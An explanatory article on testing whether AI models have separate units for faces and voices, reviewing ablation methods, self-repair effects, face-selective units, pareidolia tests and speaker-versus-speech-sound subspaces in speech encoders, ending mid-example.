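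Tasks in the same domain might share neurons only because their questions look alike. To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2-small, a model with only 124 million parameters. It answered both versions correctly for 77 percent of the language questions but for less than 10 percent of the reasoning questions, mostly because it gave the same answer to both versions. In the large models, tasks from the same domain shared 3.5 to 5.9 times as many neurons as tasks from different domains. In GPT-2 the ratio was 2.7, and it fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. Similarity between questions evidently does not explain the full pattern. But GPT-2 is hundreds of times smaller than the other models, so it differs from them in more than its ability to reason.

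The researchers also measured how similar the questions were. When they sorted the tasks into four groups by shared neurons, the groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Sorting by sentence meaning scored 0.39, and three simpler measures of similarity scored lower. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than tasks in different domains after the researchers controlled for the similarity of the questions. But this effect was only about a third as large when they used the measure based on sentence meaning as when they used the others, so similar wording or subject matter may explain some of the overlap.

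All 46 tasks used typed text, so they cannot show whether a model separates faces from voices. The same design would work well for testing this, though. A researcher could use one face task to select units, then check whether disabling them impairs other face tasks more than voice tasks.

### When the rest of the model compensates

Disabling important units can appear to do little harm because a model's later layers compensate for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a text model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model prompts about facts, such as which sport a player played, and replaced one attention layer's output with the output the same layer produced for a different prompt. The effect varied widely between replacements, so the researchers averaged it over 15 of them.

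After the damage, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's preferred answer than it had before. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect. Late layers that normally lower the preferred answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. If the same happened with faces, units that supplied 10 points of evidence for a person's name might seem to supply only 3.

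*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) uses a well-studied example in which GPT-2-small completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, which are separate attention operations within a layer, help to produce "Mary". The right name scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and removing all three heads reduces this lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss.

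The backups are hard to find in the undamaged model because they may do almost nothing there. Gong and colleagues therefore remove each remaining head twice, once from the normal model and once after removing the original three, and calculate

growth = damage when the three are missing − damage when they are present.

A backup should have high growth, while a head that is always important or always irrelevant should have little. Known backups had higher growth than other heads in 94 percent of paired comparisons. The best method that used only the undamaged model ranked the backup higher in 67 percent.

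The same method could test whether faces and voices are separate. Suppose disabling the face units barely affects face recognition, and disabling the voice units alone doesn't harm it. The researcher could then disable both sets of units together. If face recognition collapses, the voice units may have been serving as a backup, in which case the two abilities are less separate than the first matrix suggested.

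A model can appear to repair itself after a unit is disabled even when no backup takes over. Suppose a face unit adds 10 to the score for "Anna", and a later unit always subtracts 60 percent of whatever the face unit adds. Together they add 4, so disabling the face unit lowers the score by only 4. The later unit has stopped subtracting 6 points, which can look as if another part of the model had restored them. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found neurons of this kind in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small text model. They typically lowered the score of the model's answer, and lowered it less after the researchers disabled an attention head in the previous layer.

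Ahmad and colleagues call such components counterweights and think they explain self-repair in general. Of the 81 components they examined, 52 worked against the neurons that carried the verdict, 16 reinforced them, and 13 showed no reliable effect. Varying the dose can help to distinguish a counterweight from a backup. A counterweight's contribution changes in proportion to the dose from the start, while a backup's stays level until the damage is severe enough to switch it on. The distinction is not always sharp, because many counterweights began to support the answer at large doses. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes both responses in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten attention heads one at a time, the heads that suppressed the answer almost stopped doing so, and the backup heads contributed more.

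To measure how much a unit normally contributes, a researcher can disable it while holding the later components at their normal values. In the example with Anna, the later unit would still subtract 6, and the score would fall by the full 10. Gong and colleagues held the backup heads they had found at their normal values, and the lead of the right name then fell sharply. Letting the later components change instead measures how well the model performs without the unit.

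### Neurons with several functions

A neuron that helps with faces may also help with voices or grammar, so disabling it would impair all of them. The earlier example with two neurons, A = *f* + *v* and B = *f* − *v*, is an extreme case. Setting both to zero destroys the information about both the face (*f*) and the voice (*v*).

Carefully chosen replacements can avoid this. Suppose the face value is 4 and the voice value is 2, so that A is 6 and B is 2. The researcher finds a clip with the same voice but a different face, whose face value is 2, so that A is 4 and B is 0. Copying both numbers into the original run changes the face value to (4 + 0)/2 = 2 but leaves the voice value at (4 − 0)/2 = 2. Only the face information changes, although both neurons carry both kinds. This works only if the clips differ in nothing else and the researcher replaces the whole group of neurons. Replacing A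 alone would have changed the voice value from 2 to 1. Removing the face direction can also leave the voice information intact, provided the researcher has found the right direction.

### Lost answers and collapsed models

A damaged model may recognise Anna's face and still give an answer that counts as wrong. If it has to reply with the letter of an option, the damage may make it write a sentence, repeat itself or always choose the same letter. The researcher should count invalid answers separately and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. It also helps to ask a control question in the same format, such as which option contains the name "Anna". If the model fails that as well, its errors may not come from a problem with recognising faces.

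Han and colleagues give an example of judging content and form separately. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how heat changes a rubber band, this time setting the top 5 percent of neurons for a domain to zero. The model described the physics correctly but made grammatical errors when its language neurons were disabled, and it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions when its physical-reasoning neurons were disabled. A test that counted only perfect answers would have missed this difference.

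In the worst case, disabling a few neurons stops a model from producing any meaningful text. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ranked the neurons of LLaVA-1.5-7b, a model that takes pictures and text, by the strength of their activity and disabled them one after another. Disabling five neurons in its language model was enough to cause this failure, as was disabling four at another point in the same layers. The neurons were the same for all ten kinds of object in the pictures and lay near the beginning and end of the language model. In a second model, InstructBLIP, the same failure required disabling at least 1,000 neurons.

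Someone who tested LLaVA only on faces might conclude that these five were face neurons. Lu and colleagues disabled equal numbers of random neurons and saw almost no effect, but this control could not have corrected the mistake, because even a random 0.5 percent of the neurons has only about a 2.5 percent chance of including any of the five. Testing other tasks would reveal the mistake, because the model fails at everything with these five disabled, even with text alone. The researcher could then exclude any neurons that rank near the top for every category and repeat the test with the rest.

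Lu and colleagues used two scores to distinguish a loss of vision from a general collapse. Perplexity measures how unlikely a piece of text is according to a model, and rises steeply when the output breaks down. The CLIP score measures how well a description matches the picture. When they disabled 17 to 30 percent of the vision encoder's units in LLaVA, the CLIP score fell to about the level of a random description, while perplexity rose only slightly. They interpret this as fluent text from a model that no longer processes the picture properly. Disabling the critical language neurons raised perplexity from between 2 and 4 to over 7,000. Someone still has to read the answers as well, because just before the collapse the CLIP score also fell while perplexity stayed low, even though the answers already contained meaningless words.

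### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even a well-controlled, repeatable impairment can mislead researchers about what a part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understood completely, the processor of an early Atari games console. They removed each of the chip's 3,510 transistors (tiny switches) in turn in an exact simulation and checked whether *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* still started.

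Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped one or two of them. A transistor whose removal stops only *Donkey Kong* does something much simpler than run that game, such as helping to add two numbers. *Donkey Kong* needs that operation when it starts and the other two games do not, but a fourth game might. Calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would therefore be misleading, even though removing it would stop the game every time.

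Likewise, units whose loss impairs only face recognition might be comparing small differences between similar shapes, and faces could be the only material in the test that requires this. To test this, the researcher would have to add tasks that need the same operation with different material, such as telling apart similar birds or cars, and face tasks that do not need it, such as noticing whether a face is present. Jonas and Kording similarly think they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of starting a whole game.

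### What the wiring adds

Jonas and Kording also had a complete wiring diagram of the chip. They needed it to simulate the chip, but it did not show how the chip worked. Grouping the transistors by their connections produced several types, some of them related to real functions, although the chip has only one physical kind of transistor. Neural network researchers are in a similar position. McGrath and colleagues point out that these researchers know every weight and can read or change any activity, but that the weights have no labels.

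The wiring can still rule out some routes. For example, the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-Omni receives nothing from the audio encoder. The wiring can also suggest where to look. Ahmad and colleagues compared the pattern that an important neuron writes with the pattern that each later component reads. Closer matches tended to have stronger links when the researchers intervened (a rank correlation of 0.73), but the match did not show whether the later component would reinforce the neuron or work against it. Hod and colleagues grouped neurons by their connections alone. Removing these groups did unusual damage more often than chance would predict, although the average group was not always more important than a random one.

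Even when researchers can examine a whole network, more than one explanation of how it works may fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons, and had to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. Many different parts of this network could do the task perfectly on their own. Two different step-by-step procedures also matched its internal activity perfectly, even when the researchers altered that activity, and each matched in more than one place. So if a researcher finds a group of units that is enough for recognising faces, other groups in the same model may do equally well, and some of them may include the units that the model uses for voices.

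## Faces: detection, identity and expression

Researchers may use "face units" to mean units in a model that help with any of three abilities: detecting that something is a face, recognising whose face it is, or reading its expression. A unit with an activity of 5 for every face and 0 for everything else would be ideal for detection, but useless for telling Anna from Beth or a smile from a frown. Each ability also needs a different test: researchers compare faces with other things to study detection, different people to study identity, and the same people in different moods to study expression. The terminology can mislead. For example, AlKhamissi and colleagues use "face identification" in Topo-Omni to mean detection.

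### Face units without a face-specific design

*Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) reports that an image network trained to recognise both faces and objects divided into separate systems for the two. According to Miao (2025), who later removed some of this network's units and retrained it, the network learned to recognise 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object. Each filter in its last convolutional layer is a group of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of a picture. The face system was the 20 percent of these filters whose loss most impaired face recognition, and the object system was the 20 percent whose loss most impaired object recognition.

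This method selects filters by their effect on performance, so it avoids the main weakness of localizers. But it also guarantees that removing the face filters will impair face recognition, so the informative result is how much this impairs the object task. The face task was to recognise individuals, so a filter could count as a face filter because it helped with detection, identity or both.

According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the network's early stages were more general and only its final stages were dedicated to faces. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, said, "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network." That is true of its design, but one of its two training tasks was to tell people apart.

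Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) removed this influence as well in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. They trained AlexNet, an older image network, on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures without labels. The training rule rewarded similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture, and output numbers that each carried different information. A localizer still found units in every layer that preferred faces, bodies, scenes or printed words. In one late layer, 35.7 percent of units preferred one of the four. In an untrained copy, 14.6 percent did, but their preferences did not carry over to a new set of pictures. At least in this network, reliable face units required training.

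Prince and colleagues then set all the face units to zero and tested how well a classifier could sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 categories from the network's output. Accuracy on the ten worst-affected categories fell by an average of 53.2 percentage points. Disabling the scene units instead raised accuracy on the same ten categories by 2.4 points. Categories that normally activated the face units more strongly tended to lose more accuracy when those units were disabled (a correlation of −0.61 between activity and the change in accuracy). Disabling random sets of units of the same size in each layer produced no such pattern.

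However, ImageNet has no category for faces, so this experiment did not test face recognition. Disabling the face units most impaired the recognition of several dog breeds and of things that often appear with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Disabling the word units impaired the recognition of insects. The experiment shows that the groups of units have different functions, but "face" and "word" describe the pictures used to find them. Like the transistor that, when disabled, stopped only *Donkey Kong*, the units may perform some more general operation.

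People have particular trouble recognising upside-down faces. Psychologists associate this effect with specialised face processing, but it can also appear in networks trained on objects. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) took five object-recognition networks and retrained only the final layer of each to tell faces from objects. The networks were 5.0 to 8.1 points less accurate on upside-down faces than on upright ones, but no less accurate on upside-down objects. Among the units feeding the final layer, the activity of 10 to 20 percent correlated with correct answers about faces and that of 20 to 30 percent with correct answers about objects, with some units in both groups. However, the cutoff for a correlation was lenient enough that about 5 percent of units would have passed it by chance.

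### Giving a model's units positions

These networks all processed only pictures, but Topo-Omni also handles sound and text. AlKhamissi and colleagues built it by giving positions to the units of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. After each layer, they inserted one learned transformation that spreads the layer's output over a rectangular sheet and another that converts it back for the next layer. They joined the sheets of successive layers into one large sheet, with the vision and audio encoders side by side and the decoder above them. Everything that passes between layers goes through this sheet, so changing the activity there changes the model's behavior.

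They then trained the model to make nearby units respond alike. For each pair of units *i* and *j*, let *r*ᵢⱼ be the correlation between their activity over many two-second stretches of video, and let their closeness be

*c*ᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + distance between *i* and *j* on the sheet).

Immediate neighbours have a closeness of 0.5, and units four steps apart have a closeness of 0.2. The spatial loss, which the training tries to reduce, is

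spatial loss = ½ × (1 − correlation between the *r* values and the *c* values).

This measure is 0 if similarity rises perfectly with closeness, 0.5 if the two are unrelated, and 1 if the closest units are the least alike. At each training step, the researchers calculated it for 100 small neighbourhoods, some of which crossed the borders between the encoders and the decoder.

Training with the spatial loss alone could have ruined the model's abilities, so the researchers multiplied that loss by 20 and added it to an ordinary training loss. The ordinary loss rewarded the model for reproducing captions that the original Qwen model had written for 4,364 videos. On OmniBench, a test that requires pictures, sound and text together, Topo-Omni scored 43.78 percent and the original model scored 43.35 percent. This difference is small enough to be due to chance.

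### The face, speech, voice and word regions

The training included no labels for which videos contained faces or voices. AlKhamissi and colleagues used localizers to look for regions after training. The videos had unrelated soundtracks, so a unit that responded to faces could not have been responding to a sound that always accompanied them. The researchers also compared each region's average responses to ten kinds of stimulus with those of the matching region in people.

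| Preferred stimuli | Compared with | Part of the model | Correlation with the human region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Objects | Vision encoder | 0.88 |
| Objects | Printed words | Vision encoder | 0.89 |
| Scenes | Objects | Vision encoder | 0.63 (not significant) |
| Printed words | Objects | Vision encoder | 0.61 (not significant) |
| Body parts | Objects | Vision encoder | 0.38 (not significant) |
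| Spoken non-words | Scrambled speech | Audio encoder | 0.69 |

With only ten kinds of stimulus, even a correlation of 0.6 could easily arise by chance. The body region is a particularly doubtful match because it responded to faces about as strongly as to bodies.

The region for printed words concerns how words look. The units that respond most to typed sentences were in the decoder. The speech region contained 340 units in the audio encoder. These units responded to all the soundtracks with intelligible speech and less to scrambled speech, so they were not simply responding to sound.

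A separate localizer compared human voices with sounds such as water, vehicles and music. The voices came from 47 speakers and included laughs, cries and coughs as well as speech in four languages. The localizer identified a voice region in the audio encoder. AlKhamissi and colleagues describe this region as responding more strongly to speech than to laughs, cries and coughs, so it is partly a second speech region. Neither localizer compared one speaker with another, so neither could show whether any units distinguish between people's voices.

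When the researchers searched the whole sheet, they also found decoder regions that preferred certain visual categories and others that preferred voices. The speech localizer found no such cluster in the decoder. The model could combine a face with a voice in the decoder, but the researchers did not disable any of these regions.

### What the spatial loss changed

Since the spatial loss directly rewards clustering, the clusters are weak evidence about how Qwen2.5-Omni normally organises faces or voices. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore trained a comparison model on the same videos without the spatial loss. It had about as many selective units as Topo-Omni, and they were about as selective, but they were scattered across the sheet. A standard measure of clustering, Moran's *I*, was higher in Topo-Omni for every localizer. The difference was smallest for the regions found with typed text,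 perhaps because the spatial training had used video and sound.

The two models' responses also resembled those of human brain regions about equally, with average rank correlations of 0.51 for Topo-Omni and 0.49 for the comparison model. So the preference for faces evidently did not depend on the spatial loss, which mainly changed where the selective units were. An ordinary model could have separate neurons for faces and voices without those neurons forming separate patches.

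### Suppressing and driving the face units

Suppressing the most face-selective tenth of units in Topo-Omni's vision encoder almost stopped the model from detecting faces but had little effect on its detection of the other categories. AlKhamissi and colleagues calculated the units' average activity for faces minus their average activity for all the other categories, then subtracted this difference from the units' activity to suppress them or added it to drive them. Suppressing the units for bodies, scenes or objects barely changed accuracy on faces. Driving 15 percent of the face-selective units made the model report a face for nearly every picture. Driving the units for other categories had a similar but much weaker effect.

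These results are good evidence that the chosen units influence whether the model reports a face. They are weaker evidence that the units serve only faces, because subtracting a fixed amount from their activity can produce the same scores by making the model less likely to answer "face". Suppose the model answers "face" whenever some internal quantity is above 0, and this quantity is 2 for faces and −2 for everything else. Subtracting 4 makes it −2 for faces and −6 for everything else. The model would then miss every face but make no new mistakes about bodies or scenes, even though the quantity still differs by 4 between faces and everything else. Setting the units to their average activity would have removed this difference and better tested whether other categories need the same units.

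The experiment also does not establish a double dissociation. The paper reports that suppressing the body units spared face recognition, but not whether it impaired body recognition. If it did not, the face units might be easier to disrupt than the others. It also reports no test with random units. The units for other categories serve as a partial control, but the researchers pushed them along different directions.

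The researchers also did not suppress the scattered face units of the comparison model, although they acknowledge that localizers make this possible in ordinary models too. Without that test, we cannot tell whether the spatial loss, which trains neighbouring units to respond alike, made face detection more dependent on a small group of units. It could have done so even though the number of selective units stayed about the same.

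Finally, the suppressed units are in the vision encoder, so suppressing them could not affect the audio encoder. It might affect how the decoder uses a face to interpret a voice, but the experiment had no voice task that could detect this.

### Faces where there are none

A model's answer about a face can also depend little on the picture. People often see faces in electrical outlets or wood grain while knowing that nobody is there, which is called pareidolia. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* describes tests of six vision models on photographs of such illusory faces. The models had to label each one as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. In the main version of the test, the instructions described the first four categories as kinds of face, so "human" meant "a human face".

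The researchers chose 400 apparent faces that people had judged to be non-human. For each, they made three controls from the same photograph: a piece of the background, the face cut into an 8 × 8 grid of tiles and shuffled, and a blank patch of its average colour. The table gives the percentage of "human" answers for the five models that can use written descriptions.

| Model | Apparent face | Background | Shuffled | Blank patch |
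|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL classified similar numbers of apparent faces as human, but only LLaVA-1.5's answers depended on how the features were arranged. Qwen2-VL classified every blank patch as human. When the researchers prompted it for an open-ended description of each of 20 blank patches, it described a person every time, and it produced the same description without a picture. The two CLIP models, which choose the category whose written description best matches the picture, chose "human" most often when the features were out of place.

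The wording of the question also affected the results. Given only the category names, LLaVA-1.5 labeled 11.0 percent of the apparent faces and 12.0 percent of the blank patches as human. When it was also told that the picture might contain a face-like pattern and that "human" included human-like patterns, the figures rose to 96.2 and 100 percent. Different instructions can therefore change whether a model looks face-selective, even when its units stay the same.

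This could badly mislead a researcher running an ablation experiment. If they destroyed all the visual information in Qwen2-VL and then showed it photographs of real people with the same instructions, the model might still answer "human" every time and appear undamaged. Testing it on blank patches and pictures without faces as well would expose the mistake. A default answer can't explain Topo-Omni's success with faces, because the undamaged model also recognised bodies, scenes and objects.

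These tests recorded only the models' answers, not which units produced them. Image networks with simpler tasks offer some clues. The five object-trained networks described above classified 13 to 20 percent of illusory faces as faces, compared with 5 to 7 percent of ordinary objects. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) trained networks on different combinations of face and object tasks, and found that a network trained both to identify people and to categorise objects relied on face-like features when it mistook an object for a face. Some illusory faces may therefore activate the same features as real ones. If so, disabling those features should make a model less likely to report either kind of face.

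### Units that distinguish between people

A unit that detects faces responds similarly to everyone's face, so finding units that help to recognise individuals requires comparing responses to different people. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, showed 500 photographs of 50 celebrities to a network trained to recognise faces. They called a unit identity-selective if its average response differed significantly between the celebrities. Some of these units responded especially strongly to one person, and others to several. The test did not require a unit to respond more to faces than to objects.

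A classifier that used only the identity-selective units could also distinguish between 50 new people, and between cartoon versions of the original celebrities, while one that used only the remaining units could not. The identity-selective units were almost useless for telling kinds of object apart, but so was the whole network, so this result does not show that those units were more specialised for faces than the others.

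Wang and colleagues then disabled some of the units by setting them to zero, and measured how well a classifier could recognise people from the remaining activity in each layer. Disabling every unit that preferred a single person reduced recognition about as much as disabling a random 10 percent of all units. Disabling the units that preferred several people reduced it less. Disabling both groups reduced it about as much as disabling a random 30 percent, which suggests that each group can partly make up for the loss of the other.

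These comparisons don't show that the selected units mattered more than others, because the random sets were fixed percentages of each layer, not matched in size to the selected groups. If the two groups together made up 30 percent of the units, for example, they would have been no more important than average. The comparisons also can't show whether the damage was limited to one task, because the network had no other task, such as reading expressions.

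### Identity and expression in the same network

In *Challenging the Classical View*, Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network that learns to recognise people discards information about their expressions, and whether one that learns to classify expressions discards information about identity. They trained networks of the same design either to recognise 1,503 celebrities or to classify seven expressions. On new photographs, the identity network was right 26.5 percent of the time, far above the 0.07 percent expected from guessing. The expression network was right 63.5 percent of the time, close to the 65 percent that people score on the same collection.

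The researchers then froze the networks and trained a new final layer to read identity or expression from their activity. They used a different set of photographs, in which 70 people each show all seven expressions. They trained the new layer on two camera angles and tested it on a third. For comparison, they tested a network trained on aerial pictures of land, an untrained network and a classifier that received only the raw pixels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the last group of layers in each network.

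| Source of the information | Identity | Expression |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on identity | 53.8 | 44.4 |
| Network trained on expression | 20.2 | 53.4 |
| Network trained on aerial pictures | 29.6 | 33.0 |
| Untrained network | 6.1 | 16.5 |
| Raw pixels | 6.3 | 20.4 |
| Guessing | 1.4 | 14.3 |

Each kind of face network retained information about the task it was not trained on, and this information became easier to read in later layers. In the identity network, the accuracy of reading expression rose from 17.6 percent after the first layer to 44.4 percent at the end.

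Schwartz and colleagues go further and propose that learning either task helps with the other, because a network that separates out the features due to identity can more easily isolate those due to expression. The results support this only for identity training helping with expression. The network trained on identity provided better information about expression than one trained on aerial pictures. But the aerial-picture network, whose training included no faces, provided better information about identity than the network trained on expressions. General visual features could therefore explain all of the expression network's success with identity.

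The two kinds of information might still have shared the same directions within a layer. To check, the researchers averaged each person's activity over all seven expressions and found the five directions along which these averages varied most. They did the same for expressions, averaging over people. They then measured the overlap between the two sets of directions:

overlap = sum of cos²(angle) over all 25 pairs of one identity direction and one expression direction.

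The overlap is 5 if the identity and expression directions span the same subspace and 0 if every identity direction is at right angles to every expression direction. It fell from early to late layers in all three trained networks, and was lower in the two face networks than in the one trained on aerial pictures.

A low overlap can be misleading, because random directions in a large space are usually nearly at right angles to each other. In a layer with 100 units, two random sets of five directions would have an expected overlap of 25 ÷ 100 = 0.25. The third network is a useful comparison because it had the same design, and so the same number of units in each layer. Training on faces seems to have moved identity and expression further apart.

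These networks represent identity and expression in the same layers but along increasingly separate directions. This resembles the newer theory of human face perception, in which the same brain areas contribute to recognising both. The finding does not establish that identity and expression are causally independent in the networks, because the researchers trained new layers to read the information and never removed any of it. They could have removed the five identity directions and checked whether a new final layer still recognised expressions, then removed the expression directions and checked identity.

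The same photographs would suit a test of a vision-language model, which has to answer both questions with one set of weights. Suppose the model sees Anna looking angry, and a researcher replaces the activity of some units with their activity for a photograph of Anna looking happy, taken from the same angle. If those units represent expression separately, the model should call her happy but still recognise her as Anna. If the researcher instead replaces the activity of identity units with their activity for an angry Beth, the model should name Beth but still call the face angry. If the two effects came from different units or directions, they would show a double dissociation between identity and expression. Neither suppressing Topo-Omni's face units nor damaging identity-selective units could have revealed this.

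## Voices: who is speaking and what is said

The same sound carries a speaker's identity and words, whereas a face and a building usually occupy different parts of a picture. The vibration of the vocal folds sets the pitch, and the throat and mouth then strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. These resonances determine which vowel a listener hears, but they also differ from person to person. Pitch helps identify the speaker, varies with mood and, in languages such as Mandarin, distinguishes one word from another. So even 40 milliseconds of sound can contain evidence about who is speaking, what they are saying and how they feel. Qwen2.5-Omni processes all of this sound in one audio encoder.

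Most tests of whether a network represents the speaker separately from the words use stand-alone speech encoders, not whole omni-modal models. Researchers train these encoders on recordings with no labels for who is speaking or what is said, for example by having them predict the next moments of speech from the previous ones.

### Testing for separate directions

Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, tested whether these models represent speakers and speech sounds along different directions. Their largest model, CPC-big, turns each 10 milliseconds of speech into a vector of 512 numbers. They gave it about eight minutes of reading by each of 40 people and labelled each vector with its speaker and one of 39 speech sounds, such as the "s" in "sit".

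They then averaged all the vectors from each speaker. Over eight minutes, everyone produces a similar mixture of sounds, so the differences between these 40 averages mostly reflect the speakers. Averaging all the vectors for each sound, whoever produced it, gave 39 averages that mostly reflect the sounds. Next they found the directions along which each set of averages varied most, as Schwartz and colleagues did for identity and expression. (This method is called principal component analysis.)

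For each of the 20 main speaker directions, they found the closest sound direction and calculated

similarity = |cos(angle between the two directions)|.

The similarity is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for directions along the same line. It averaged 0.13 and never exceeded 0.26, so even the closest pairs were about 75 degrees apart. But random directions in a 512-dimensional space would average roughly 0.1, so these angles alone do not show that training separated speakers from sounds.

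*Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (Mohamed, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provided the missing comparison with untrained models. In an untrained copy of CPC-big, the two main speaker directions were strongly aligned with the two main sound directions. Mohamed and colleagues also removed speaker directions one at a time, largest first, and measured how much of the variation between the sound averages remained. Much more remained in the trained CPC-big than in the untrained copy, and five other trained encoders also scored highly. One of the five was HuBERT, where the contrast was weaker because even an untrained version scored fairly high in its last layers.

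Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when the speaker directions are removed. If **z** is a vector of activity and **u** is a speaker direction of length 1, the new vector is

**z**′ = **z** − (**z** · **u**)**u**.

This sets the activity along **u** to zero and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. They did this for all 40 speaker directions, then trained new probes to identify the speaker and the sound. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three encoders. Guessing would identify the speaker 2.5 percent of the time.

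| Encoder | Speaker: before | Speaker: after | Sound: before | Sound: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC-big | 99.6 | 17.7 | 74.8 | 74.6 |
| CPC-small | 89.8 | 15.3 | 63.5 | 62.8 |
| APC | 84.5 | 14.5 | 63.7 | 63.3 |

The removal eliminated most of the readable information about speakers and hardly any about sounds. Simply subtracting each speaker's average from their vectors worked almost as well. It lowered speaker accuracy in CPC-big to 23.9 percent and left sound accuracy unchanged, so much of the difference between speakers was a constant shift in activity.

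The result was weaker for new speakers. When Liu and colleagues found the speaker directions using 251 other speakers, removing the main 57 directions left speaker accuracy at 34.5 percent. The separation was also incomplete. When they analysed the averages for every combination of speaker and sound, two of the main directions carried information about the sounds as well as distinguishing men from women.

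### Which conclusions depend on the method

Removing speaker directions while sparing the sounds shows only a single dissociation. Naowarat and colleagues tested both halves of a double dissociation in the eleventh of HuBERT's 12 main layers, using five methods to find the directions. They found the speaker directions with one group of 40 people and tested them on another 40. The table gives the percent accuracy of new probes after each removal, for three of the methods and for random directions. Guessing would score 2.7 percent on speakers and 7.8 percent on sounds.

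| How the researchers chose the directions | Speaker directions removed: speakers | Speaker directions removed: sounds | Sound directions removed: speakers | Sound directions removed: sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 79.9 | 87.8 | 79.9 | 87.8 |
| Random | 77.4 | 87.6 | 77.5 | 87.6 |
| Weights of an ordinary probe | 63.0 | 87.6 | 77.4 | 85.6 |
| Averages, as in Liu and colleagues | 54.3 | 87.5 | 78.9 | 29.6 |
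| LEACE | 54.4 | 87.5 | 78.8 | 29.6 |

When the directions came from averages or LEACE, removing either set mainly impaired the matching task, a double dissociation in what probes can decode. When they came from the weights of an ordinary probe, removing the sound directions barely affected sound recognition, because copies of the information remained, as in BERT. Using only that method, a researcher might have concluded that HuBERT had no distinct sound directions.

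Removing the speaker directions did almost no harm to the recognition of sounds, whichever method was used. The claim that these directions contain only speaker information did not hold across methods. A probe using only the speaker directions found from averages identified 61.3 percent of sounds but just 18.1 percent of speakers. A probe using 40 random directions identified 57.7 percent of sounds, so HuBERT evidently spreads information about sounds widely. The directions found by LEACE were much more specific to speakers, with 11.7 percent of sounds and 48.9 percent of speakers identified.

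The researchers also did not find a small set of directions that held all the information about speakers in general. They applied LEACE to 1,172 speakers and removed 40 directions, but probes could still identify 39.7 percent of new speakers. Removing 500 of the layer's 768 directions reduced this to 6.9 percent and lowered sound accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Removing 700 brought speaker accuracy close to chance, but sound accuracy fell to 63.4 percent.

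LEACE worked almost perfectly when the researchers used the same 40 people to find the directions and test them. So a few directions may be enough to separate the voices of a fixed group of people, such as the celebrities a model has learned to name, even if the same few directions don't work for everyone.

### Where in a model the speaker is easiest to identify

The results also depend on the layer. According to *Where Does Timbre Hide?* (2026), probes identify speakers best in the first few layers of four speech encoders. One is Whisper, the starting point for Qwen2.5-Omni's audio encoder. In another, WavLM, accuracy on one Mandarin speech dataset fell from about 97 percent in the early layers to 76 percent in the last layers.

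Training affects this pattern. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) compared versions of a speech model that were trained differently. Speakers became easier to identify towards the later layers of a version trained to recognise speakers, but harder in one trained to transcribe speech, a task that depends little on who is speaking.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no audio encoder, so any processing of voices must happen in its decoder. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026) found that pitch was easiest to read in layer 4 of 48, speech sounds in layer 11, and speaker identity in the early-to-middle layers. In later layers, identity and speech sounds became much harder to read, while the speaker's gender remained easier to read.

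However, Rahul and colleagues gave the model recordings without any question, so it had no instruction to track the speaker. They also probed only the vectors at the audio positions. If they had asked who was speaking, attention could have moved the answer to the vectors at the question's positions, where their probes would have missed it. They did not alter the model's activity, so their results do not show which layers it needs to recognise a voice.

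### What the averages miss

Even if the speaker and sound directions were perfectly separate, the two abilities could still depend on each other. Suppose Anna and Beth pronounce "s" and "sh" differently, and one neuron responds as follows.

| | "s" | "sh" | Speaker's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Beth | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Sound's average | 0 | 0 | |

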